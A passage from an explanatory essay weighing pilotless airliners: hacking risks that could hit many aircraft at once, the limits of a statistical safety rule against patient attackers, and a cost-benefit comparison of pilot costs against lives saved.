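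Security is harder to settle because part of the risk belongs in *f*. Removing pilots would end deliberate crashes by pilots, but an attacker who broke into the software or the radio link would no longer have to overcome anyone on board. An attack could also reach many aircraft at once. One attack every 50 years that destroyed ten airliners would cause about as many losses as pilots now cause on purpose. Years without an attack would not be good evidence against a future one, because the 3/*p* rule assumes a steady chance of failure, while an attacker can wait for the right moment and look for a new weakness.

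Even if pilots saved slightly more flights than they lost, they might not be worth what they cost. The US transport department has recently valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, and assuming 100 deaths per accident, spending $35 billion a year on pilots is worthwhile if they prevent a net total of at least 27 fatal accidents a year, or about 0.7 per million flights. The pilots in the first invented example prevent nearly 9 per million, far more than needed. Pilots who prevented only 0.1 per million would fall short, and the same money might save more lives elsewhere. The European test does not allow accepting more accidents to save money, however large the saving.
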